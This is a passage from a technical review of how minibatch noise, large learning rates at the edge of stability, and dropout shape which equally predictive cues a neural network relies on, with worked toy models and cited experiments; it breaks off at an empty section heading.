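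Experiments with deep networks agreed with part of this theory. Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, replacing ReLUs with a smooth activation function. They counted a neuron as vanished if the norm of its weights was below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as identical if the distance between their weights was within 10% of their norms. Many layers developed large groups of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, but the ratio η/B alone does not explain the complicated effects of changing the batch size.

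In another experiment, training loss and test accuracy levelled off after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Networks that trained longer at this rate before it fell to 0.01 had fewer independent neurons and higher final test accuracy.

We cannot tell from these counts whether different seeds preserve the same features. Neurons in a fully connected layer are interchangeable, and independent initial weights make each equally likely to vanish. The number assigned to a vanished neuron does not matter by itself, because renumbering the neurons does not change the function. But if some neurons respond to an animal's shape and others to the background, two networks could lose the same number of neurons and end up relying on different cues.

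### When noise changes only the timing

Deep linear networks offer a case where noise leaves the final function unchanged. From small initial weights, such networks learn in stages. The loss stays almost constant near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill, then drops as the network learns a new direction and approaches the next saddle. Gradient descent learns the strongest direction first. In a two-layer network, the response w to a direction of strength s follows

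dw/dt = 2(s − w)w,

so the time it takes to learn is roughly proportional to 1/s.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) added minibatch noise to this analysis. Without label noise, the variance of the minibatch noise in each direction of a two-layer network is proportional to (s − w)²w². The noise is zero before learning begins, peaks at w = s/2 and returns to zero at w = s. In four-layer networks, it peaks at w = 0.6s. In the paper's experiments, SGD learned the directions in the same order as gradient descent, though usually more slowly, and approached the same final values.

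Chen and colleagues assume a different kind of noise, which explains why they find that noise can keep weak directions from being learned. In their model, the noise remains proportional to the network's response even when that response is correct, whereas in the model of Corlouer and colleagues it falls to zero as the error does. If label noise is added to the latter model, the responses continue to fluctuate around their final values.

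The agreement with gradient descent also depends on the data. Corlouer and colleagues assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, so the network must learn every direction to reach zero loss. Every run therefore ends with the same function, and the noise affects only when the network learns each part of it.

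## Sharpness reduction in full-batch gradient descent

Full-batch gradient descent has no minibatch noise, but there are still some equal-loss solutions where it cannot settle. If the loss around a solution curves too steeply for the step size, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights move away. In neural networks this movement also tends to lower the sharpness, so large steps can produce some of the same preference for flatter solutions that noise does.

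### The 2/η limit

Take a single weight x with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηh)x.

If the curvature h exceeds 2/η, the factor 1 − ηh is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 19 multiplies x by −0.9 at each step, so x shrinks. A curvature of 21 multiplies x by −1.1, so x is more than 100 times larger after 50 steps.

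With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The largest eigenvalue reaches the limit first, so gradient descent can settle at a solution only if the sharpness there is at most 2/η.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Training can work even if the sharpness does not stay below 2/η throughout. In experiments published in 2021 in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches 2/η, which they called progressive sharpening. In the regime that follows, called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovers near 2/η while the loss keeps falling, though no longer at every step.

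*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, in which a Vision Transformer, an image classifier, was trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, so the sharpness limit was 200. The sharpness passed 200 at about step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the oscillations died down. The second-largest eigenvalue reached the limit at about step 3,600, after which the weights oscillated in two directions at once.

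Researchers still largely can't explain why neural networks sharpen as they train, but they have a clearer explanation for the later drop in sharpness. Sharpness doesn't rise on a quadratic loss, because the curvature is the same everywhere.

### How the cubic term lowers the sharpness

The valley used earlier to explain label noise, with loss ½h(s)x², already contains the mechanism. Near a position s₀ on the valley floor, the loss is approximately

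½h(s₀)x² + ½h′(s₀)(s − s₀)x².

The second term is cubic because it is a product of three small displacements. It produces the push toward lower curvature whenever x is not zero. Here the instability keeps x away from zero, as label noise did in the earlier example.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, worked this out for a general loss. Let u be the top eigenvector, x the displacement along it and S the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

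∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The middle term produces the oscillation. The last one makes every step also descend the sharpness, at a rate that grows with x². Write y for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, one step then changes the two quantities as follows:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²).

The number α = −∇L·∇S measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. Training goes through a cycle of four stages:

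1. While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, y is positive and the oscillation grows exponentially.
3. When |x| exceeds √(2α/β), the cubic term outweighs progressive sharpening and the sharpness falls.
4. When the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks until the sharpness can rise again.

In these equations, the cycle repeats forever around a balance point where the sharpness is exactly 2/η and |x| is √(2α/β). Damian and colleagues note that a change of variables turns the equations into a standard model of predator and prey populations.

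The researchers also proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to a smoother path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof assumes progressive sharpening and allows only one eigenvalue to reach the limit. It covers on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, so it does not show where training ends. In experiments with small image classifiers and a two-layer Transformer trained on film-review sentences, gradient descent stayed close to this path throughout training. After a few cycles, the oscillation settled at the predicted balance point.

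### Gradient flow with a ceiling on sharpness

Gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, cannot oscillate, so it stops matching gradient descent at the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues proposed a replacement, the central flow, that averages out the oscillation but keeps its effect on the sharpness:

dθ/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where t counts steps and σ² is the average of x². Below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. At the limit, only one value of σ² stops the sharpness from rising further, namely 2α/β. This is the squared size of the oscillation at the balance point.

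The equation is equivalent to removing the part of the gradient step that would raise the sharpness above 2/η and keeping the rest. The weights move along the boundary of the stable region until ordinary descent starts to lower the sharpness, and then they leave it. When several eigenvalues reach 2/η, a matrix replaces σ² and keeps all of them from exceeding that limit.

The learning rate therefore sets both the speed of training and the ceiling on sharpness, but only the ceiling changes the path through weight space.

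The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the central flow comes from testing its predictions. In the Vision Transformer run, the weights under gradient descent stayed close to those of the central flow but moved far from those of gradient flow. When three eigenvalues had reached the limit, the central flow also predicted the average size of the oscillation in each of the three directions. It was accurate for several other architectures, but less so at very large learning rates. Errors were also more common with cross-entropy loss than with squared error.

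On a manifold of equal-loss minimizers, ∇L is zero, so the central flow stops at any point where the sharpness is at most 2/η. It does not continue toward the flattest solution, as training with label noise and small steps can.

### Derivations and rival models from 2026

*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) identifies a setting in which the central flow emerges as a limit. The loss is g + εh, where g forms a steep valley, h slopes gently along its floor and ε is small. The weights jump between the valley walls at every step, the sharpness cycles over about 1/√ε steps, and the weights drift along the floor over about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε tends to zero, the drift follows the central flow. Berthier matched terms of equal size without bounding the rest, so he presents the result as a well-supported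 conjecture.

The analysis also suggests why the cycles fade in experiments, although they are permanent in the simplified equations. In an example with two weights, the cycles fade if one valley wall is sufficiently steeper than the other and grow if the walls are nearly equally steep. When a second eigenvalue reaches the limit, there is generally no balance point, so the fluctuations persist, as they do in neural networks.

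Two other models follow the cycles as well as the drift. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) uses separate equations for the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. The size grows at a rate proportional to S − 2/η, so it takes time to respond when the sharpness crosses the limit. Edge flow therefore reproduces the initial overshoot, whereas the central flow holds the sharpness exactly at the limit. Rod flow treats two consecutive sets of weights as the ends of a rod that moves and turns.

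Researchers disagree about how much these additions achieve. Marion argues that the original rod flow fails to capture self-stabilization when training first reaches the limit. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, corrected an error in rod flow, and the corrected version followed gradient descent through this transition. Berthier finds that the newer models often get the size or timing of the cycles wrong, so they improve only slightly on the central flow.

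The models differ more in their fluctuations than in their long-run paths. In one of Marion's experiments, edge flow and the central flow ended closer to each other than either was to gradient descent. Regis and Chewi show that averaging rod flow over the cycles gives the central flow, and they derive versions of both flows for momentum and Adam. Large steps therefore rule out largely the same region of weight space in each model.

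### A cut-off on the share of a cue

In the squared model with amplitudes of 2 and 1, the sharpness at a solution is 4(1 + p), where p is the share of the stronger cue. A solution is stable when its sharpness is below 2/η, so the largest stable share is 1/(2η) − 1, if that lies between 0 and 1.

| Learning rate | Sharpness limit | Stable shares of the stronger cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | all |
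| 0.3 | 6.67 | below 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 5 | below 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | only 0, exactly at the limit |

When η is below 0.25, the limit does not affect which solution training reaches. Between 0.25 and 0.5, it rules out solutions that rely too much on the stronger cue. Above 0.5, no solution is stable.

The exact updates show how a run leaves an unstable share. Let c₁ and c₂ be the contributions of the two cues to the output, and let r = c₁ + c₂ − 1 be the error. Each step gives

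c₁ ← c₁(1 − 4ηr)²

c₂ ← c₂(1 − 2ηr)².

As with label noise, a small error of either sign shifts the prediction toward the weaker cue. Suppose η = 0.3, c₁ = 0.90 and c₂ = 0.11, so the output is 1% too large. After about 20 steps the output swings between roughly 0.63 and 1.25. As the stronger cue loses share, the sharpness falls and the swings shrink, and the run ends with its share at about 0.65. A run that starts at a share of 0.3 stays very close to that value, because the initial error dies out within a few steps.

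The change can be large even when training starts far from any solution. With both weights initially at 0.01, the stronger cue ends up contributing about 99% of the prediction at η = 0.2, but only about 65% at η = 0.3. Label noise would keep lowering this share toward zero, whereas full-batch gradient descent stops lowering it once the oscillation dies out. Training stays at the edge of stability only temporarily here because the solutions all have the same loss, so nothing pushes the sharpness back up. Berthier makes the same point about valleys with level floors.

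If both amplitudes equal 1, the sharpness is 4 at every share. A learning rate below 0.5 makes all the solutions stable and a higher one makes none of them stable, so the limit cannot break the tie. The other models with equal cues behave as the convexity rule would suggest:

- With cubed weights, the sharpness is highest when one cue supplies the whole prediction. A learning rate of 0.25 leaves only shares between about 0.14 and 0.86 stable.
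- With weights raised to the power 3/2, the sharpness is highest at an even split. A learning rate of 0.8 leaves only shares below about 0.06 or above about 0.94 stable.

Large steps thus keep both cues in use in the cubed model but only one in the other model. They don't favour a particular cue in either model, as the symmetry argument requires.

### The stability limit for minibatches

Minibatches lower the limit when examples differ in curvature. Consider one direction in which the examples have average curvature h and variance v. For a batch of B independently drawn examples, the batch curvature has variance v/B. One step multiplies the displacement x by 1 minus η times the batch curvature, so on average it multiplies x² by

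(1 − ηh)² + η²v/B.

The average of x² does not grow if

h + v/(Bh) ≤ 2/η.

For a full batch sampled without replacement, the second term disappears and the original limit returns. If half the examples have zero curvature in this direction and the other half have 2h, then v = h². With η = 0.1, the largest stable average curvature is 10 for single examples, 16 for batches of four and about 19.4 for batches of 32, compared with 20 for the full batch. Fewer solutions are therefore stable with smaller batches at the same learning rate. The earlier limit from Wu and colleagues describes a related effect across many directions.

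In the two-cue model, every photograph has the same curvature at a given solution, so v = 0 and batch size has no effect on the cut-off. In a real network, a solution with similar curvature across all examples could remain stable while another with the same average curvature but more variation between examples does not.

Damian and colleagues report that the sharpness behaves similarly over a whole run of SGD, but that this behaviour has no equally simple description. They suggest that the curvature penalty Damian, Ma and Lee derived for label noise could act as a soft barrier, because it becomes infinite as the sharpness approaches 2/η. The sharpness would then stop rising where this penalty balances progressive sharpening, somewhat below the full-batch limit.

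### Does full-batch training need noise?

Minibatch noise may be replaceable when the goal is accuracy on data like the training set. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues argued in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) that full-batch training can match SGD on CIFAR-10 when explicit regularization replaces the noise. Damian and colleagues found that larger learning rates improved test accuracy in full-batch training, but Cohen and colleagues note that the best results usually require small batches as well. Equal test accuracy would not show that two networks use the same cues if those cues agree in the test images as well as the training images.

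Self-stabilization may need a small disturbance to start the oscillation, which the instability then amplifies, because gradient descent never leaves an exact solution, however high the sharpness. In a more realistic example from Berthier, x shrinks almost to zero before the sharpness reaches 2/η. The sharpness then rises far above this limit before the oscillation is large enough to oppose it, and the final correction is so large that training diverges. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some push across the valley, which could come from the gradient, noise or rounding errors. Marion similarly finds that starting with a larger oscillation reduces the overshoot, and suggests adding a little noise along the top eigenvector.

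The solution that full-batch gradient descent reaches also depends on the initial weights. Each run is deterministic, apart from rounding, but runs from different starting points can end at different stable solutions. With amplitudes of 2 and 1 and η = 0.3, runs that start at shares of 0.1 and 0.5 both stay almost where they started. The stability limit narrows the range of possible outcomes, but it selects a single solution only when just one share is stable.

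Noise can also change whether large steps help. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) studied sparse recovery in diagonal linear networks. According to a summary by García Malaxechebarría and colleagues, large steps can consistently improve SGD in this setting while making gradient descent worse.

The shrinking product w₊w₋ in these networks may explain this. A full-batch step multiplies it by 1 − η²g², where g is the average of the error times the input. When the inputs vary independently, g is largest for the inputs that matter. Large steps therefore shrink the effective starting weights α mainly for those inputs, which biases the final solution against using them. If α is 0.001 for relevant inputs and 0.01 for the others, the penalty per unit of coefficient is roughly 50% higher for a relevant input, since the penalty grows with the logarithm of 1/α.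 Under SGD, positive and negative values of the error times the input do not cancel, so the shrinkage is similar for all inputs of the same size, and the solution becomes sparser without this extra penalty on the relevant ones.

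## Dropout and input noise: one cue or both

Minibatch noise and large steps affect how training moves over a fixed loss, while dropout also changes the loss. Randomly removing parts of the model causes errors that the intact model would not make, and their average acts as a penalty on the weights. This penalty can determine how the model uses two equally predictive cues, but the result depends on whether dropout removes the cues or the hidden units, which compute intermediate values between the inputs and the output.

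### The penalty from dropping inputs

A linear model computes the weighted sum f = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. At every training step, input dropout independently keeps each input with probability q and sets the rest to zero. It divides the kept inputs by q so that each input's average value stays the same. After training, the model uses all its inputs unchanged.

An input xⱼ treated this way has mean xⱼ and variance xⱼ²(1 − q)/q. The masks are independent, so the variances of the terms in the sum add up. The average squared error of a random output equals the squared error of its mean plus its variance, which gives an average loss of

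E[(f − y)²] + ((1 − q)/q) Σⱼ wⱼ² E[xⱼ²].

This loss omits the factor ½ used in earlier sections. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) derives the penalty as a special case of a formula that also covers logistic regression.

Now let both cues equal the label s, and let q = ½. The average loss becomes

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂².

A model that uses only the first cue does best with w₁ = ½, where its loss is ½. It outputs the correct label when the cue is present and zero when the cue is missing, so its squared error is 1 in half of all steps. A model that uses both cues does best with weights of ⅓ each, which lower the loss to ⅓. It loses both cues in only a quarter of the steps, and in the other three quarters its output is off by ⅓.

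Because the penalty is strictly convex, the even split is the only minimum for any q between 0 and 1. If training descends half of this loss, as in earlier sections, each step on average multiplies the difference w₁ − w₂ by 1 − η(1 − q)/q. With η = 0.01, the difference falls to a third of its initial size in about 110 steps at q = ½ and about 1,000 steps at q = 0.9. Label noise acts more slowly because its effect per step is proportional to η² instead of η.

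The masks keep changing, so the weights fluctuate around the even split. At q = ½ and η = 0.01, the share of the first cue has a standard deviation of about 0.025 at the end of training. Lowering the learning rate reduces this spread.

### Ridge, lasso and Gaussian input noise

Ridge regression adds a multiple of Σⱼ wⱼ² to the squared error, as weight decay does under plain gradient descent. In a linear model with squared loss, adding independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every input has exactly the same effect, because it adds σ² Σⱼ wⱼ² to the average loss. Dropout also penalizes squared weights, but it multiplies each one by the average square of its input. Wager and colleagues describe it as ridge regression on inputs rescaled to the same size.

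This difference matters when the cues have unequal amplitudes. The contribution of cue j is cⱼ = aⱼwⱼ. The dropout penalty is proportional to c₁² + c₂², whatever the amplitudes, while the ridge penalty is proportional to c₁²/a₁² + c₂²/a₂².

| Penalty | Share of the first cue, equal amplitudes | Share of the stronger cue, amplitudes 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | any value from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Ridge or Gaussian input noise | ½ | 0.8 |
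| Input dropout | ½ | ½ |

Gaussian noise of a fixed size disturbs the weaker cue more, relative to its amplitude, so the model relies more on the stronger one. Dropout removes a cue completely whatever its amplitude, so the model relies on both cues equally. Rescaling the inputs to equal variance before training makes ridge regression and Gaussian noise give an even split too.

Zou and Hastie use the term "grouping effect" for the tendency to give highly correlated features similar coefficients, and they trace it to how ridge regression treats correlations. Up to an overall shrinkage, ridge regression with penalty strength λ gives the coefficients that ordinary least squares would give if every correlation between features were divided by 1 + λ. For dropout on standardized inputs, λ = (1 − q)/q, so 1 + λ = 1/q and dropout multiplies every correlation by q. At q = ½, the model fits two exact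 duplicates as if their correlation were ½. Least squares then has a unique solution, which by symmetry gives the duplicates equal weight.

For nearly duplicate features, Zou and Hastie's bound on the gap between the coefficients scales as 1/λ, so under input dropout it is nine times looser at q = 0.9 than at q = ½. *On grouping effect of elastic net* (Zhou, 2013) showed that the bound also holds for coefficients of opposite signs.

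### Classification and cues that disagree

With the logistic loss, which is common in classification, the penalty no longer grows in proportion to the squared weights. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2014) proved that if one weight grows without limit while the others are zero, the penalty approaches at most (1 − q) ln 2, or about 0.35 at q = ½. A model can therefore put a very large weight on a single cue and incur only a limited penalty, whereas ridge and lasso penalties grow without limit as the weight grows.

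The penalty is even lower when the model uses two cues that always agree. As both weights grow, it approaches (1 − q)² ln 2, or about 0.17 at q = ½, because the prediction is a guess only when both cues are missing. Helmbold and Long also proved that, at this value of q, raising the weight of an unused cue from zero initially lowers the penalty if that cue agrees with the one already in use. They conclude that dropout favors spreading the prediction across cues that agree.

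The result reverses when cues sometimes disagree. If two cues' contributions ever have opposite signs, the penalty grows without limit as their weights grow together. Dropout can then make the model rely on one cue where another method would combine many.

Helmbold and Long constructed an example of this with n features, where n is even. The first feature matches the label 90% of the time. Of the other n − 1 features, exactly n/2, chosen at random for each example, match the label and the rest oppose it. A majority vote among these features is always right, although each alone is barely better than chance. Logistic regression with a weak enough ridge penalty classifies every example correctly. With dropout at q = ½ and more than 125 features, the error rate is at least 10%, because the model puts too much weight on the first feature. The majority is only one feature, so dropping about half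 the features often changes the result of the vote.

Dropout also treats rare cues differently. Wager and colleagues showed that its approximate penalty in logistic regression is proportional to

Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) xᵢⱼ² wⱼ²,

where πᵢ is the predicted probability of one class for example i. A cue costs nothing in examples where it is absent, since xᵢⱼ is zero there, and little where the model is confident. In a simulation, they placed all the useful information in 50 features, each active 4% of the time, and added 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. On test examples with at least some useful features active, dropout reached an accuracy of 73%, compared with 66% for a ridge penalty. Over all test examples the accuracies were 55% and 53%. These are averages over 100 runs with 75 training examples each.

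### Cues that differ in reliability or ease of learning

Spreading the prediction over two cues is not always an improvement. Suppose the first cue always matches the label and the second matches it 90% of the time. With squared loss and no dropout, the best model ignores the second cue. Input dropout gives the second cue about 16% of the total weight at q = 0.9 and 37% at q = ½, because it is a useful substitute when the first is dropped.

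Whether this helps depends on which cue is still valid after training. Dropout adds some unnecessary reliance on the background if the animal's shape is the reliable cue, but it makes the model rely partly on shape if the background was the reliable cue in the training photographs. In both cases, the cue that was more reliable in training still decides the classification when the two conflict, because its weight is larger (about 0.40 versus 0.24 at q = ½). Dropout only makes the model less confident in that classification.

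Input dropout does more to offset a difference in learning speed. Suppose both cues are perfectly reliable but have amplitudes of 10 and 1. Plain gradient descent from zero weights gives the stronger cue 99% of the prediction, because the error disappears before the weaker cue has contributed much. With dropout at q = ½, the stronger cue alone can bring the average output only halfway to the label. The remaining error keeps raising the weaker cue's weight until the two contributions are equal.

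This result requires dropout to remove whole cues. In a photograph, a cue usually covers many pixels, and both the animal and the background remain recognizable if half the pixels are missing. In a simple model where m₁ identical inputs carry the first cue and m₂ carry the second, input dropout gives every input the same weight, so the first cue's share of the prediction is m₁/(m₁ + m₂). If the animal covers 1,000 pixels and the background covers 9,000, the animal's share would be only 10%.

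### Dropping hidden units

Dropout inside a network usually removes hidden units. Let unit k have incoming weights uₖ₁ and uₖ₂, an activation function φ and an outgoing weight vₖ. If dropout acts on the hidden layer and both cues equal s, the activation and the penalty are

hₖ = φ(uₖ₁x₁ + uₖ₂x₂) = φ((uₖ₁ + uₖ₂)s)

penalty = ((1 − q)/q) Σₖ vₖ² E[hₖ²].

The training outputs and the penalty depend on uₖ₁ and uₖ₂ only through their sum. Moving weight from one cue to the other leaves this sum unchanged, so hidden-unit dropout does not favour any particular split between the cues.

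Random masks do not break the tie either, because uₖ₁ and uₖ₂ receive identical gradients under every mask, so their difference stays at its initial value. If φ is linear, this initial difference alone determines how strongly the unit responds to a photograph in which the cues conflict. The masks can affect the share only indirectly, through the outgoing weights that combine the units' responses. Small initial weights will usually give a share close to ½, with or without dropout.

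*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) proves that hidden-unit dropout does equalize one quantity across units in networks with one hidden layer of linear units. At every global minimum of the average dropout loss, the product of the norms of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights is the same for all units. For a simpler network that reconstructs its input using the same weights in both layers, this holds at every local minimum, at any nonzero dropout rate. In experiments with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, averaged over 50 runs, the variance of these products quickly fell to zero, and it fell faster with stronger dropout.

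Their penalty sums, over units, the squared norm of the incoming weights times the squared norm of the outgoing weights. This formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Applying it to two tied cues that are exact duplicates would give a term uₖ₁² + uₖ₂², which wrongly favours an even split. The correct term is the average squared activation, (uₖ₁ + uₖ₂)², which has no such preference because it depends only on the sum of the two weights.

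The same principle applies beyond linear units. In *Dropout*, Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) analysed dropout in the last hidden layer of a deep network, where the penalty again depends on the average squares of the activations. A network can lower such a penalty by copying one cue into many units, so dropout prevents it from relying on one unit but not from relying on one cue. With 100 linear units and q = ½, the lowest average loss is 1/101 whether all the units respond to the background or half respond to the background and half to the animal.

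If separate units respond to separate cues, equalizing the units' contributions can affect each cue's share. For example, if three units respond only to shape and one only to background, equal contributions give shape a share of ¾. The choice among equal-loss solutions then depends on how many units respond to each cue, which can vary with the initial weights. If each of 100 units came to respond to one of the two cues independently and with equal probability, shape's share would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05.

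### Separating the penalty from the noise

In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) tested how much of dropout's benefit comes from its average penalty and how much from the randomness of individual steps. They averaged the loss on each training example over k independent masks before taking a step, which leaves the average loss unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise by k. In recurrent language models trained on two small text collections, validation performance worsened as k increased. Adding noise with the original covariance restored performance, which is strong evidence that the randomness itself was helping.

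They also derived an approximate penalty for deep networks, which multiplies each hidden unit's squared activation by a measure of how strongly the loss curves when that activation changes. The table compares training methods on Penn Treebank, a collection of about 888,000 words and other tokens. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower values are better.

| Training method | Best validation perplexity |
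|---|---|
| Ridge penalty | 112.04 |
| Approximate dropout penalty, no dropout noise | 84.52 |
| Approximate dropout penalty with matching noise | 72.99 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 |

The noise helped less with more data. On WikiText-103, which has about 103 million tokens, a Transformer language model reached a perplexity of 29.45 without regularization and 23.39 with ordinary dropout. Averaging over masks to reduce the noise gave 23.13 with two masks and 23.14 with four, so the noise had no measurable benefit. On a fifth of the data, averaging over four masks raised the perplexity from 46.05 to 47.40.

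These experiments measured prediction quality but did not test which cues the models used. The gradient calculation above shows that, when two cues are exactly tied, neither part of hidden-unit dropout updates the two incoming weights differently. The noise could still affect the choice between cues that pass through different units.

### Dropout and features in trained networks

Experiments suggest that dropout can reduce the number of features a network represents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks on three tasks at once. In each task, the network had to decide whether the number of ones among four input bits was odd or even. The hidden layers had between 16 and 128 units, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9. The paper reports that higher dropout rates steadily lowered the effective number of features, by up to 50%. The reduction was sharp in narrow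 networks and weaker in wide ones.

The paper proposes that each feature must occupy several units to survive dropout, which leaves less room for other features. This is consistent with the calculation for copied cues and suggests that dropout could eliminate a less useful second cue in a narrow network. However, the experiment varied features needed for different tasks, so it did not test whether dropout removes one of two cues for the same task.

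A targeted form of dropout can reduce reliance on a misleading cue. *FairDropout* (2025) reserves some neurons for memorizing training examples and switches them off after training. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst-performing group was about 45% with these neurons active and about 80% with them off. With them active, the network performed almost the same as one trained normally, so the improvement came from removing these neurons at test time. The result does not show that dropping random units during training would have the same effect.

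Ordinary hidden-unit dropout also does not inherently favour a cue that is harder to learn. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained classifiers on images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 picture. A standard ReLU network relied mostly on the digit, the simpler cue, but changing the activation function could make it rely more on either part. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analysed linear networks trained on clustered data in which some clusters have more examples than others. The features that these networks learned fastest still strongly influenced the output after training, and experiments with a ReLU network and a ResNet-18 gave similar results. Under hidden-unit dropout, a network can lower the penalty by copying such an easy cue into more units, without learning the harder one.

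### What happens when the cues conflict

A model that uses both cues can still work when one is missing. After input dropout at q = ½, the two weights are ⅓ each, so the model outputs ⅓ for a cow against a blank wall and classifies it correctly, whereas a model that used only the background would output zero.

A cow on sand is harder to classify because the two contributions have opposite signs. The output is w₁ − w₂, which is zero when the weights are equal. In practice, the random dropout masks leave a small difference between the weights, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. About half of all runs would therefore classify the photograph as a cow and half as a camel, even though dropout brings the share close to ½ in every run.

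More background cues make the classification consistent across runs, though not necessarily correct. Suppose sand, sky and vegetation each predict the label as well as the animal's shape does, and each occupies one input. Input dropout at q = ½ gives all four inputs a weight of 0.2. If the shape indicates a cow and the other three indicate a camel, the output is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so every run classifies the cow as a camel, apart from rare large fluctuations.

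## Learning rate and reliance on spurious cues in experiments

Experiments suggest that the learning rate can change which cues a real network uses. Most pair a core cue, which determines the correct label, with a spurious cue, which usually agrees with the label in training but is unrelated to it in testing. As in the earlier tests with conflicting cues, accuracy on examples where the two cues disagree shows which one the network uses.

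### Higher learning rates and core cues

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on many such datasets at a range of learning rates. In their parity data, each input contains two strings of bits, and the label depends on whether the longer string has an odd or even number of ones. The parity of the shorter string is easier to learn, but it matches the label in 90% of training examples and only half of test examples. The other datasets use images.

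| Dataset | Core cue | Spurious cue | Conflicting training examples | Network | Learning rates | Range of test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | longer string | shorter string | 10% | fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 55.3–85.7% |
| Moon-star | moon or star | position in the image | 10% | fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 74.3–81.2% |
| Colored MNIST | shape of a digit | colour of the digit | 2.5% | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3–91.5% |
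| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of image corruption | 10% | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.5 | 35.2–47.8% |
| Double MNIST | left digit | brighter right digit | 2.5% | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0–95.7% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The lowest accuracy on the parity data was close to the 50% that a network would get by using only the shorter string. These networks trained at a constant learning rate, with batches of 100 examples and no weight decay, until they classified every training example correctly. The results are averages over at least three seeds.

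The effect depended on the architecture. On Colored MNIST, accuracy ranged from 55.7% to 86.4% for a ResNet50 but only from 72.7% to 76.1% for a fully connected network.

Barsbey and colleagues also fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image model already trained on a large collection of photographs. On CelebA, where the two cues are gender and hair colour, accuracy on the worst-performing group ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds against backgrounds that usually match their habitat.

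The core cue is more reliable than the spurious one in these datasets, but a large network can still reach perfect training accuracy with either. About 1,500 of the 60,000 training images in Colored MNIST have a misleading colour. A network can classify all the images by shape, or it can use colour and memorize the 1,500 exceptions. The learning rate therefore affects which of two solutions the network learns when both fit the training data equally well.

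### Confident mistakes on conflicting examples

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates work through the examples in which the cues conflict. Networks tend to learn the simpler, spurious cue first at any learning rate, so they initially get these examples wrong. At a high rate, the weights and outputs grow quickly, which makes the mistakes confident. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example is

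ln(1 + e^(−m)),

where the margin m is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. The loss approaches zero as a correct answer becomes more confident, but it keeps growing as a wrong answer does.

Suppose 2.5% of the examples conflict, and the network gets only those wrong but is equally confident on every example. If the margins are 1 on the correct examples and −1 on the conflicting ones, the conflicting examples contribute about 10% of the total loss. At 5 and −5, they contribute about 95%. Their share of the total slope, which determines how strongly they push the outputs, rises less, from 6.5% to 79%. Most of that rise occurs because the slopes for the other examples fall nearly to zero.

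Large updates then disrupt the parts of the network that rely on the spurious cue. Barsbey and colleagues argue that this disruption is too weak at a small learning rate, so the network keeps the cue and memorizes the exceptions. They proved that the ratio of the two groups' losses grows at least exponentially as the outputs scale up. The proof does not involve the learning rate, and they support the claim that higher rates produce larger outputs early in training only with experiments.

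Test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the batch loss that came from conflicting examples during training. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the learning rate could affect both quantities separately. In another experiment, a ResNet18 started training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.1, which later fell to 0.001. The network gained almost the full benefit of the high rate when the drop came after 1,000 steps, or about two passes through the data, so the important changes seem to happen early in training.

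High learning rates also produced sparser activations, as in earlier experiments with large steps. But test accuracy improved at rates too low to increase sparsity, so sparser activations probably did not cause the improvement.

### Comparison with other training settings

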